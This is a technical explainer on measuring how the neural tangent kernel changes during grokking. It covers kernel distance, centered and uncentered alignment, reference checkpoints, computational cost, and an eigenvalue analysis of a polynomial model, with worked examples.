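# Measuring how the neural tangent kernel changes during grokking

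## What are grokking and the neural tangent kernel?

In grokking, a neural network gets nearly all of its training examples right, keeps failing on other examples for a long time, and then, with no new data, starts to get those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*. In one of their runs, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned division modulo 97 from half of the table of possible divisions. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely moved until step 100,000 and did not catch up until close to step one million.

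One of several explanations for the delay, and the one considered here, is that the network first fits the training data using the features its random starting weights provide, and only later learns features that suit the task. Researchers can test this explanation with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix built from the network's gradients, because the matrix stays the same as long as the network uses its initial features.

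### Two standard tasks

Most measurements of grokking come from modular addition, the task of finding the remainder when a + b is divided by p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of a and b. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The input is the sequence "a b =", with each number coded as a list of 113 entries that are all zero except one. This coding contains no information that 5 is next to 6, or even that the symbols are numbers. The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the one with the highest score is its answer.

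Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single update on the whole training set. The optimizer was AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Nanda and colleagues put the end of the memorizing phase at about epoch 1,400, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

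Comparing timings requires a precise grokking onset, defined as the first training step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold, rather than an estimate such as "around epoch 10,000". The choice of threshold affects the measured onset. Power and colleagues counted steps to 99% test accuracy. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, used 10% for small feed-forward networks but 80% for a transformer, whose test accuracy often passed 10% early and then fell back below it.

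Low thresholds can also mislead on addition, because a + b = b + a. A network that has memorized 3 + 8 can answer 8 + 3 without having learned to add. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found that test accuracy on addition was above chance well before grokking, matching the level that such swapping would produce. Pracher and colleagues prevented this in one experiment by listing each unordered pair only once, which leaves 4,753 examples for p = 97.

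The delay also depends on the size of the training set. On a related task, the composition of permutations, Power and colleagues found that with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together, with little delay between them.

Sparse parity is the second standard task. The input is a string of n entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The k positions are the same for every string, and the network has to discover them. Merrill and colleagues used n = 40 and k = 3, with 1,000 training strings and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Test accuracy jumped from chance (50%) to 100% long after the network had fitted its training set. The task is hard because there are 9,880 possible triples and, over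 random strings, any one or two of the three relevant entries carry no information about the label. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the earlier settings for both tasks, with p = 113 for addition and three relevant entries out of 40 for parity.

### From gradients to a kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the NTK to describe training in terms of a network's outputs instead of its weights. Write θ for the vector of all parameters, f for the list of the network's outputs on all training examples, and y for the list of targets. Let J be the matrix of gradients: each row belongs to one output on one example, and its entries give the rate at which that output changes with each parameter. The empirical NTK is

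K = JJᵀ.

Each entry of K is thus the inner product of two gradients. If the entry is large and positive, a small gradient step that raises one output also raises the other. If it is zero, a gradient step on the first output doesn't change the second, to first order. In the run on addition modulo 97 by Pracher and colleagues, 2,376 training examples with 97 outputs each give K more than 50 billion entries, so in practice researchers work with reduced versions of the matrix.

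K governs training for a simple reason. Take the squared loss ½‖f − y‖² and gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The parameters then move at the rate

dθ/dt = −Jᵀ(f − y),

and by the chain rule the outputs move at J times that rate:

df/dt = J dθ/dt = −JJᵀ(f − y) = −K(f − y).

The residual f − y is the error left on the training examples. The same argument works for an input x outside the training set. The output at x changes at a rate equal to minus the sum, over the training examples, of each example's residual times the kernel entry between x and that example. Under this kind of training, the network's outputs on test inputs therefore change only through K. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the kernel "communicates loss information from train points" to test points.

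Real training runs depart from the formula in several ways. Weight decay adds a second term. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, replaces f − y with a different error signal. AdamW rescales the step for each parameter separately, so K alone no longer determines how the outputs change. One can still compute K at any step of such a run, but it is less closely related to the change in outputs than in plain gradient descent.

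### Lazy and rich training

Suppose that K never changed. The equation for the outputs would then be linear, with the solution

f(t) = y + e^(−Kt)(f(0) − y).

The eigenvectors of K are the directions that K only stretches. The part of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so the network fits patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and may take extremely long to fit those with small ones. If K is invertible and the initial outputs are zero, the prediction for a new input x converges to k(x)K⁻¹y, where k(x) is the row of kernel entries between x and the training examples. This is the formula for kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. Because the similarities are fixed before training begins, the final predictions are too.

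In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called training lazy when the loss falls a lot but the gradients of the outputs hardly change. K then stays almost fixed, and the network acts as a linear model in its parameters, though it may still be nonlinear in its inputs. In rich training, also called feature learning, K changes substantially.

A tiny network shows the difference. Let f(x) = u(w · x), with one number u and one vector w as parameters. The gradient with respect to u is w · x, the gradient with respect to w is ux, and so

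K(x, x′) = (w · x)(w · x′) + u²(x · x′).

The first term compares two inputs only along w, while the second compares them equally in every direction. If training turns w towards a direction that matters for the task, pairs of inputs that agree in that direction get larger entries in K. This is a simple example of feature learning. But if u and w are very large at the start, a tiny relative change in them is enough to fit the targets, so w hardly turns and K barely changes.

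Large initial weights are therefore one route to lazy training. Another is to multiply the network's output by a large factor α. This has the same effect as large initial weights if the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. With either method, experimenters need to keep the initial output small, usually by subtracting it from the network's output. A third route is to make the network very wide. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, under their scaling of the weights. However, Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks performed worse as training became lazier.

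Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that grokking is a late transition from lazy to rich training. In their account, the network memorizes during the lazy phase, when it fits its training set much as kernel regression with the initial NTK would. It fails on test examples because that kernel is poorly suited to the task. Later, K changes and the network finds a solution that generalizes. They expect grokking when the leading eigenvectors of the initial kernel match the labels poorly, when the training set is large enough to permit generalization but too small to make it immediate, and when training starts out lazy. They developed the idea on a small polynomial model and also showed that changing α could lengthen or eliminate the delay in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

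That last result is less conclusive than it seems. In the same transformer, Kumar and colleagues found that the loss soon stopped matching the linearized network's loss, although grokking still followed. They concluded that the move from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that the effects of α can be confounded with those of other training settings. A delay alone is also not evidence that the kernel changed, since linear models with fixed features can grok too, as Pracher and colleagues point out. Computing K during training is a better way to test whether the kernel changes.

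We need to measure both how much K changes and whether it moves towards the task. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) combines the two when it describes the rich regime as one in which the kernel "evolves toward the target function". In sparse parity, K with random initial weights gives all 40 entries roughly equal weight when comparing two strings. A network that came to rely on the three relevant entries would have a very different kernel, but so would a network that relied on three irrelevant ones, and its test accuracy would still be at chance. Kernel distance, which compares the current K with the initial one, could be equally large for both networks. Kernel-target alignment can distinguish them because it compares K with the labels. The hypothesis requires K to move little while the network memorizes, and then to move in a useful direction.

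### Loss can change while accuracy stays flat

The hypothesis is also about timing, which depends on whether generalization is judged by the accuracy curve or the loss curve. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer has the highest score, while loss depends on the scores themselves. Suppose the correct answer has a score of 0.10 and its one rival 0.50, with targets of 1 and 0. If the correct answer's score rises to 0.49, the squared loss falls by half, from 0.53 to about 0.26, but the model's answer stays wrong until that score rises by another 0.02.

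Pracher and colleagues use this to explain why grokking looks so abrupt. Each test example has a margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score among the wrong answers. The example counts as correct only when its margin is above zero. If the margins of many examples grow smoothly and cross zero at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though nothing inside the network has changed suddenly.

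In actual runs, loss and accuracy can diverge in more than one way. In the division run of Power and colleagues, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, while test accuracy barely changed. Kumar and colleagues plotted loss and accuracy for one network that learned addition modulo a small prime without weight decay. Training accuracy was perfect by about epoch 2,000, when training loss was still around 0.06 and falling towards zero. So a network with perfect training accuracy can still have a residual, which by the equation above can keep changing the outputs. Test loss dropped below 0.06 at about epochs 3,000 to 4,000, which is when test accuracy rose. If K began to change at epoch 2,500 in such a run, it would change before test accuracy rose, but perhaps not before test loss began to improve.

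Measuring accuracy can even make generalization look delayed when it isn't. When the target is a continuous quantity, researchers must choose how close a prediction has to be to count as correct. Kumar and colleagues re-examined a task in which one network learns to imitate another, and found that the accuracy curves showed grokking under some tolerances but not others, even though the training and test losses fell together throughout. This problem doesn't arise in modular addition and parity, which have definite right answers.

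A network can also keep changing while its loss is flat. In the run on addition modulo 113, training and test loss both stayed level between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. But when Nanda and colleagues kept only the periodic components of the outputs that the final network would rely on, the loss computed from those components was already falling during this period.

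## How are kernel distance and kernel alignment calculated?

A kernel matrix is a table of numbers, so comparing two kernels means comparing two tables of the same size. Write ⟨A, B⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries of A and B, and ‖A‖ for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The cosine similarity of the two tables is

cos(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

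The formula equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. For arbitrary tables it can fall to −1, but for two kernels computed on the same examples it never falls below 0. Kernel distance and kernel-target alignment both use this formula, but they compare K with different things.

### Distance from an earlier kernel

Let K₀ be the NTK at the start of training and Kₜ the NTK at step t. Kernel distance is

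D = 1 − cos(Kₜ, K₀),

and the relative Frobenius change is

R = ‖Kₜ − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖.

If every entry of K doubles, D stays at 0 while R rises to 1. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, this doubling would make the outputs follow the same path twice as fast. D is therefore the better measure of change in how the network compares examples, because R also changes when the kernel only grows or shrinks. If r = ‖Kₜ‖/‖K₀‖, then R² = 1 + r² − 2r(1 − D).

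D is also much less sensitive than R to small changes. Suppose that training adds a new pattern E to K₀, with ⟨E, K₀⟩ = 0 and a norm one tenth that of K₀. Then R is 0.1 but D is only 0.005. If E doubles in size, R doubles to 0.2 and D roughly quadruples, to 0.019. So when a kernel moves away from its initial value at a steady rate, the curve of D stays close to zero for a while and then bends upwards, even though the rate hasn't changed. Any claim that K was "almost fixed" while the network memorized should therefore state which measure was used as well as its value.

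To see when K is moving, rather than how far it has gone, one can compare successive checkpoints, Δ steps apart:

V = [1 − cos(Kₜ, Kₜ₊Δ)] / Δ.

For the same reason, rates from this formula are not comparable between runs with different checkpoint spacing. When K changes smoothly, the numerator grows with the square of Δ for small Δ, so checkpoints 200 steps apart give about twice the rate of checkpoints 100 steps apart. Replacing the numerator with the angle between the two kernels, arccos(cos(Kₜ, Kₜ₊Δ)), largely removes the problem.

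The kernel's rate of change can reveal things that its distance from the initial kernel K₀ obscures. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found that the NTK of deep networks changed rapidly and chaotically early in training, then at constant velocity. In such a run, the distance from K₀ may already be large before anything relevant to grokking happens, and the question is whether the rate changes again later.

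### Alignment with the labels

For a task with two classes, code the labels as +1 and −1 and collect them in a vector y. The matrix yyᵀ then has the entry +1 for each pair of examples with the same label and −1 for each pair with different labels. Since ‖yyᵀ‖ = ‖y‖², the cosine similarity between K and this matrix is

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²).

This is kernel-target alignment. The numerator adds up the entries of K for same-label pairs and subtracts those for different-label pairs.

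Under gradient flow, the squared loss falls at the rate (f − y)ᵀK(f − y), which equals the numerator, yᵀKy, when all the outputs are zero. *Two Speeds of Learning* applies this argument to the last layer. If one froze the network's features and trained a new final layer from zero, the loss would at first fall at a speed proportional to the numerator. Once a network has fitted its training data, its outputs are far from zero, and the remaining error f − y may point in a different direction from y. Alignment late in training therefore describes how well the kernel is suited to learning the labels from scratch, rather than the current speed of learning.

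With more than two classes, a matrix Y replaces the vector y. Each row of Y represents one example, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and zeros elsewhere, so the entries of YYᵀ are 1 for pairs of examples with the same label and 0 for all other pairs.

Alignment values should be compared with a baseline, such as the alignment of the identity matrix, K = I. Under this kernel, each example is similar only to itself, so nothing learned about one example carries over to another. For n examples with ±1 labels, its alignment with the labels is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four examples and about 0.03 for 1,000. With C equally common classes, the alignment of I with YYᵀ is √(C/n), or about 0.20 for the 97 classes and 2,376 training examples in the addition task that Pracher and colleagues used. An alignment of 0.2 would therefore be well above the baseline in sparse parity with 1,000 examples,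 but about equal to it in the addition task.

A reaches 1 only if K is a multiple of yyᵀ. A kernel that gives equal weight to 25 perpendicular directions, one of them y, has an alignment of 0.2. *Two Speeds of Learning* describes a case in which alignment is low although the classes are fairly easy to tell apart. The means of two classes differ by 0.2 in one direction, while both classes have a variance of 10 in another. The similarity of two examples then depends almost entirely on the second direction, which is irrelevant to the labels, but a linear rule based on the first could still classify most examples correctly. Alignment is therefore an imperfect guide to how accurately a kernel could classify the examples.

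For modular addition, researchers can replace the labels with a more specific pattern, one of the waves from which the correct answers are built. Pracher and colleagues represent this wave as a vector u of length 1 and define the strength of the kernel along it as Λ = uᵀKu. Λ is not divided by a norm, so it doubles when K doubles.

### A worked example with four points

Suppose four examples have labels y = (1, 1, −1, −1). The vector z = (1, −1, 1, −1) also splits them into two pairs, but this split is unrelated to the labels, since y · z = 0. Two networks start training with the kernel K₀ = I, and one ends with the kernel yyᵀ and the other with zzᵀ.

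For the first network, ⟨I, yyᵀ⟩ is the sum of the diagonal entries of yyᵀ, which is 4. The norms are ‖I‖ = 2 and ‖yyᵀ‖ = 4, so the cosine similarity is 4/8 and the kernel distance is 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the second network. The relative Frobenius change is √12/2, or about 1.73, for both networks.

The two networks differ in alignment, which is (y · y)²/(4 × 4) = 1 for yyᵀ and (y · z)²/(4 × 4) = 0 for zzᵀ. Both networks began at 0.5, the alignment of the identity matrix on four points. The second network has learned a feature, and its kernel has moved as far as the first network's, but the feature is useless for this task.

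Suppose we add 3 to every entry of both final kernels, or 3·11ᵀ in matrix form, where 1 is the vector of four ones. In the first kernel, the entries for same-label pairs become 4 and the others become 2. A shift like this occurs whenever the gradients of all examples gain the same extra component, orthogonal to the rest. For example, a bias on the output has this effect because raising it raises the output equally for every example.

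Before the constant was added, yyᵀ and zzᵀ were at a distance of 1, the maximum for two kernels. Afterward, the sum of the products of their entries is 9 × 16 = 144 and each has a squared norm of 16 + 144 = 160, so their cosine similarity is 0.9 and their distance is 0.1. The shared constant accounts for 90% of each matrix's squared norm, although it is the same for every pair of examples and so doesn't help distinguish them.

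### Removing the mean feature

The remedy is to subtract the average gradient from the gradient of each example before taking inner products. In terms of K, this amounts to

K_c = HKH, with H = I − 11ᵀ/n.

Each entry of K_c equals the original entry minus its row mean, minus its column mean, plus the mean of the whole matrix. In the example, centering removes the constant 3 and leaves yyᵀ and zzᵀ unchanged, because y and z each sum to zero. The centered distance between the two kernels is therefore 1 again.

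| Kernel | Distance from I | Alignment with y | Centered alignment with y |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| yyᵀ | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| zzᵀ | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| yyᵀ + 3·11ᵀ | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1 |
| zzᵀ + 3·11ᵀ | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, defined centered alignment as

ρ(K, L) = ⟨K_c, L_c⟩ / (‖K_c‖ ‖L_c‖),

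where L is the matrix of label products. They proposed it as a replacement for the uncentered version, which other researchers had introduced about a decade earlier. One of their arguments is a small example in which all points of one class lie at (−1, 0), all points of the other lie at (1, 0), and the kernel is x · x′ + 1. The classes are perfectly separable whatever their sizes, and centered alignment is always 1. Uncentered alignment is 0.71 when the classes are equally large and rises to 0.91 when one class makes up 90% of the points. The task has become no easier, so the rise is an effect of class balance alone.

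They also tested how well alignment, with and without centering, correlates with the accuracy of predictors built from a range of kernels. On three of five datasets the two versions did almost equally well, with correlations between 0.94 and 1.00. On a fourth, the correlation was 0.96 with centering and 0.86 without. On the fifth, a set of DNA sequences called Splice, it was 0.95 with centering and −0.45 without, so higher uncentered alignment tended to go with lower accuracy.

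Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the same formula under a different name. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, used it to compare the activations of different layers and networks, and wrote it as

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L)),

with HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)². Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. The factor (n − 1)² cancels, and tr(KHLH) equals ⟨K_c, L_c⟩. If L is the initial NTK, 1 − CKA is a centered kernel distance. If L is yyᵀ, CKA is centered kernel-target alignment. A plot labelled "CKA" could therefore show either, and a reader has to check what the second matrix was.

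CKA stays the same if one rotates the features or multiplies them all by one constant, but it changes if one stretches some directions more than others. Some other measures ignore every invertible linear transformation, including such stretching. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any such measure gives the same value for all full-rank representations with at least as many features as examples. Each parameter of a network supplies one feature of the NTK, and networks that grok usually have far more parameters than training examples, so such a measure would show no difference between the kernel before and after training.

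The term CKA is also used for a formula without centering. Kumar and colleagues call their measure centered kernel alignment and cite both of these papers, but the formula they print, yᵀK₀y/(‖K‖‖y‖²), is the uncentered alignment A. The population version in their appendix, which replaces sums over examples with averages over the input distribution, isn't centered either. How much this matters depends on the labels. Cortes and colleagues showed that centering one of the two matrices is enough to center the numerator. If the labels average zero, as in balanced parity, centering therefore leaves yᵀKy unchanged and changes only the norm of K. Centering can never increase that norm, so the centered value is at least as high as the uncentered one. In the polynomial task of Kumar and colleagues, however, the target is half the square of a number, so its average is above zero and centering would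 change the numerator too.

Centering removes information that affects training. The equation for the outputs contains K, not K_c, and a large shared component moves all the outputs up or down together. But without centering, a change in the size of the mean gradient can change the alignment even if the network distinguishes the classes exactly as before. In the table, adding the constant lowers the first kernel's alignment from 1 to 0.32. Plotting both centered and uncentered alignment would show whether a feature of the curve comes from the mean.

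### Training examples, test examples or both

Computing K requires choosing a set of examples. Pracher and colleagues measured the kernel on the training examples for addition modulo 97, Kumar and colleagues evaluated the initial kernel on the test set, and *Two Speeds of Learning* reports alignment on each set separately. At each step of plain gradient descent, however, the change in test outputs depends on K only through the rectangular block that pairs test examples with training examples.

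That block can differ greatly from the other two. Suppose that every training example has the gradient ya and every test example has the gradient −ya, where y is the example's own label and a is a fixed unit vector. The kernels on the training examples and on the test examples are then both yyᵀ, and each has an alignment of 1. The block between them is −yyᵀ, so each step that moves the training outputs closer to their labels moves the test outputs away from theirs. If the test gradients instead lay along a vector perpendicular to a, training would not change the test outputs, though the alignment on each set alone would still be 1.

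For the block K× between test and training examples, the corresponding measure is

A× = y_testᵀ K× y_train / (‖K×‖ ‖y_test‖ ‖y_train‖).

Unlike the alignment of a square kernel, it can be negative, and in the first case above it is −1. Kernel distance needs no change, since the cosine formula also works for rectangular tables. The extreme cases are unlikely in a real network, where training and test examples pass through the same weights. But a milder version of the problem is likely in grokking, because a network that memorizes treats training and test examples differently. A rise in alignment on the training set alone is therefore weak evidence that test predictions are about to improve.

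Lin (2026), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, avoided the choice by computing the kernel on all pairs of examples in the dataset, so the matrix contains all three blocks. Its kernel distance combines the blocks, weighted by the size and number of their entries. With 70% of the data in the training set, as in Lin's experiment on addition modulo 29, 49% of the entries pair two training examples, 42% pair a training example with a test example, and 9% pair two test examples.

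### Outputs and layers

A network for addition modulo 97 has 97 outputs, so K has a 97 × 97 block of entries for every pair of examples. Lin used two ways of turning this four-dimensional array into an ordinary matrix. The first keeps every entry and arranges the blocks into a matrix with a row for each combination of example and output. The second keeps only the entries for a single output c, which measure how strongly a step that changes the score for c on one example changes the score for c on another. The second matrix is far smaller but omits the effects between different outputs.

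Pracher and colleagues reduced the kernel differently, using a true-label projection that keeps only the gradient of each example's correct output. For two examples with the labels 5 and 12, the entry is the inner product of the gradient of output 5 on the first example and the gradient of output 12 on the second. The projection omits the gradients of the outputs for wrong answers, so the projected kernel might change little if a network became more accurate by lowering those outputs.

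They then averaged the entries over all examples with the same pair of labels to get the label kernel, a 97 × 97 matrix that records how similarly the network treats any two answers. Averaging removes the differences between individual examples, which makes periodic structure across the labels easier to see. But the usual alignment formula no longer works, because averaging YYᵀ in the same way gives the identity matrix. High alignment would then mean that the network treats all answers as unrelated, whereas the useful structure in modular addition is the relation between answers. So they looked for waves in the eigenvectors of the label kernel or, in another experiment, compared it with the label kernel of an already trained network.

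The label kernel depends on whether averaging comes before or after normalization. For their plots, Pracher and colleagues first averaged the entries by label and then divided each by the square root of the product of the two matching diagonal entries. For the comparison with a trained network, they first scaled each example's gradient to length 1 and then averaged. Suppose label A has two examples with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1), while both examples of label B have the gradient (1, 0). Averaging first gives a similarity of 0.95 between A and B, because the longer gradient dominates the average for A. Scaling first gives 0.5. It also leaves a diagonal entry of 0.5 for label A, which shows that the gradients of its two examples are orthogonal. Averaging first loses this information because it sets every diagonal entry to 1.

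Alignment also depends on which parameters are included in the kernel. K is a sum over parameters, so it splits exactly into one kernel per layer. If the output is Wφ(x), where φ(x) is the list of activations that enter the last layer, then the gradient of any output with respect to its own row of W is φ(x). The last-layer NTK is therefore the matrix of inner products φ(x) · φ(x′), repeated once for each output. *Two Speeds of Learning* uses "NTK alignment" to mean the centered alignment of this last-layer kernel. Kumar and colleagues use the same phrase in their plots for the uncentered alignment of the kernel for all parameters, so the two curves could differ for the same network.

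In the small network from the previous section, f(x) = u(w · x), the full kernel is (w · x)(w · x′) + u²(x · x′), and the last-layer kernel is the first term alone. If u grows during training and w stays the same, the full kernel changes shape but the last-layer kernel doesn't change. If only w changes, turning towards a useful direction, the last-layer kernel fully reflects the turn, but the full kernel changes less because its second term stays the same. In Lin's network for addition modulo 29, one group of large eigenvalues came from the first layer alone, and another was clearest when the kernel included both layers. Measuring only one layer would have captured these groups incompletely.

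### The reference checkpoint

Kernel distance is usually measured from the initial kernel. This works well for detecting the first departure from lazy training, but less well for tracking later changes. Suppose that the kernel in the four-point example changes from I to zzᵀ while the network memorizes, then from zzᵀ to yyᵀ when it generalizes. The distance from I is 0.5 both after memorization and after generalization, so a plot of these two checkpoints would show no change. The distance between the two checkpoints is 1, the largest possible.

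One solution is to use the previous checkpoint as the reference, as in the rate V. Another is to use the kernel at the end of the memorizing phase, so that only later changes are measured. If the final kernel is the reference, the curve shows how soon the eventual structure appears, but only if the kernel has stopped changing by the end of the run.

A fourth option, the checkpoint at grokking onset, is a poor reference. Any checkpoint's distance from itself is zero, so a curve measured from the onset always reaches its lowest point there, whatever the network did. This can make it look as if the kernel reached its final form as test accuracy rose.

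Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, investigated whether networks have reached their final form at the onset of grokking, defined as the first step with a median test accuracy of at least 90%. Truong trained feed-forward networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the weight norm of each run at a chosen level, and measured the effective rank of the embedding, the table of learned vectors that represent the input numbers. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that these vectors use substantially.

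In the addition runs that grokked fastest, the effective rank fell from about 50 at the onset to about 7 at the end. At the weight norms where the network fully generalized, the effective rank at the onset was typically three to five times its final value. The decline took a median of 17,000 to 18,000 steps after the onset, about as long as the network had taken to reach the onset. Stricter or looser tolerances for how close the rank must be to its final value gave delays between 0.65 and 1.46 times the time to onset.

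Readings at the onset were also misleading about differences between runs. At two neighbouring levels of weight norm, the effective rank was 46 and 48 at the onset but about 42 and 12 by the end. The first network was a borderline case whose test accuracy levelled off near 99%. The discrepancy between onset and end was smaller for a one-layer transformer, whose embedding values at the onset were 1.3 to 1.5 times the final ones.

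A reference taken late in training could also be misleading. In some runs with weak weight decay, the effective rank stayed at about 22 for a while after grokking, then dropped to about 4 as the weight norm roughly doubled. Anyone who stopped training before the drop would have mistaken 22 for the final value. Truong's procedure therefore includes a check that the reference value has levelled off.

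Truong measured weights and did not compute the NTK, so the delays and ratios may not carry over to it. But the network's gradients depend on its embedding, so a large reorganization of the embedding would probably change K as well. Unless K has been measured long after the onset in a given run, there is no good reason to treat its value at the onset as final.

### Memory and computing time

The choice between these versions often depends on the computing resources they require. Pracher and colleagues' network for addition modulo 97 has 194 inputs, 256 hidden units, 97 outputs and no biases. Its 74,496 parameters make it tiny by current standards, but with 2,376 training examples, K has 230,472 rows. The table gives the size of each version at four bytes per number.

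| Version of the kernel | Rows and columns | Memory | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 230,472 | 212 GB | 230,472 |
| One output | 2,376 | 23 MB | 2,376 |
| True-label projection | 2,376 | 23 MB | 2,376 |
| Label kernel | 97 | 38 kB | 97 or 2,376 |
| Last layer | 2,376 | 23 MB | none |

The gradients for the full kernel take up another 69 GB. Multiplying them to obtain K requires about 8 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, or about 13 minutes at ten trillion operations per second. The true-label projection requires 97² = 9,409 times fewer operations and takes less than a tenth of a second at the same speed. The label kernel takes even less computation if one averages before scaling, because its entries are then inner products of average gradients, and a single backward pass gives the average gradient for one label. Scaling before averaging requires the gradient of every example.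 The last-layer kernel needs only the activations from a forward pass.

To compute a distance without holding all of K in memory, one can calculate the kernel in pieces and keep running totals of ⟨Kₜ, K₀⟩ and the two squared norms. The numerator of alignment equals ‖Jᵀy‖², which takes one backward pass to compute. To estimate the norm of K without forming K, one can draw many random vectors v of +1s and −1s, compute Kv = J(Jᵀv) for each, and average ‖Kv‖². This average approximates ‖K‖², but its random error may be hard to tell from small changes in the kernel early in training.

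Another option is to use fewer examples. With 200 training examples instead of 2,376, the full kernel shrinks from 212 GB to 1.5 GB. Cortes and colleagues proved that the difference between the centered alignment of a sample of m examples and that of the whole distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The sample has to be the same at every checkpoint, because otherwise a change in the examples would look like a change in the kernel.

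Computational demands also limit how precisely anyone can date a change in the kernel. Pracher and colleagues recorded accuracy every 100 updates, but computed the eigenvectors of the label kernel at only nine points in a run of 20,000 updates, with none between updates 3,000 and 6,000. A change at update 3,100 would look the same as one at update 5,900. Saving the weights during training makes it possible to compute any version of K after the run, at whichever saved steps turn out to matter. For this network, each checkpoint takes up 0.3 MB, so saving one every 100 updates would require about 60 MB.

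## Why must the kernel change for a network to generalize on these tasks?

A wide network's initial kernel can represent the solutions to these tasks, but it needs more training examples to find them than the network usually has. This is clearest in a polynomial model where every quantity has a formula. A symmetry argument leads to a similar conclusion for modular addition.

### The polynomial model

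Kumar and colleagues studied a network with D inputs and N hidden units:

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

Training changes only the weight vectors wᵢ. The factor α scales the output and so controls laziness, while ε sets the strength of the quadratic part of each unit's response. The inputs have independent normal entries with variance 1/D, and the target is y = ½(β · x)². To generalize, the network has to learn the direction of the fixed vector β.

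Two averages over the hidden units describe the whole network: the mean weight w̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ and the second moment M = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ. Substituting φ into the formula for f gives

f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

The NTK depends on the same two averages. The gradient of f(x) with respect to wᵢ is (α/N)(1 + ε wᵢ · x)x. Taking the inner product of the gradients at x and x′, and adding up over the hidden units, gives

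K(x, x′) = (x · x′)[1 + ε w̄ · (x + x′) + ε² xᵀMx′],

apart from a constant factor α²/N, which affects neither kernel distance nor alignment. In a wide network with random initial weights, w̄ = 0 and M = I, so the initial kernel is

K₀(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)².

### Why the initial kernel needs about D² examples

An eigenfunction of K₀ is a function g for which the average of K₀(x, x′)g(x) over all inputs x equals λg(x′), where λ is the eigenvalue. Eigenfunctions play the same role for the whole input distribution as the eigenvectors of a kernel matrix do for a finite set of inputs.

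For g(x) = xᵢ, a single input entry, the squared term in K₀ averages to zero by symmetry, and the average of (x · x′)xᵢ is x′ᵢ/D, so linear functions have the eigenvalue 1/D. For a product xᵢxⱼ of two different entries, the linear term averages to zero and the squared term gives 2ε²x′ᵢx′ⱼ/D², so the eigenvalue is 2ε²/D². The functions xᵢ² − |x|²/D have this same eigenvalue, but |x|² has a larger one.

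| Functions | Number | Eigenvalue | Value for D = 100, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | D | 1/D | 0.0100 |
| \|x\|² | 1 | ε²(D + 2)/D² | 0.0102 |
| Other quadratic | (D − 1)(D + 2)/2 | 2ε²/D² | 0.0002 |

The paper's main text gives the last eigenvalue as 2ε/D², but K₀ contains ε², and the appendix derives 2ε²/D². The two values differ by a factor of ten at ε = 0.1. The appendix, however, omits ε² from the eigenvalue of |x|².

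As long as the kernel stays fixed, training can only add combinations of these functions to the network's initial output. There are D(D + 3)/2 of them, or 5,150 for D = 100, and the target is a combination of them. With at least that many noiseless examples, generally only one combination fits all the labels, so kernel regression finds the target. With fewer examples, many combinations fit, and kernel regression favors those built from functions with large eigenvalues. This gives an advantage to linear functions, although the target has no linear part. Kumar and colleagues estimate the number of examples needed as 1/λ, which is D²/(2ε²) with the appendix's eigenvalue. Unlike the number from the counting argument, this estimate depends on ε, but both grow as D².

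The fixed kernel can learn one part of the target sooner. The target splits into

½(β · x)² = ½[(β · x)² − |β|²|x|²/D] + |β|²|x|²/(2D).

The last term is a multiple of |x|², so about D examples are enough to learn it. But when D is large, |x|² is close to 1 for nearly every input, so this term is close to the target's average value. The direction of β appears only in the bracket, which has the small eigenvalue. A network that learned only the last term would still have about two-thirds of the squared loss of a network that always outputs zero.

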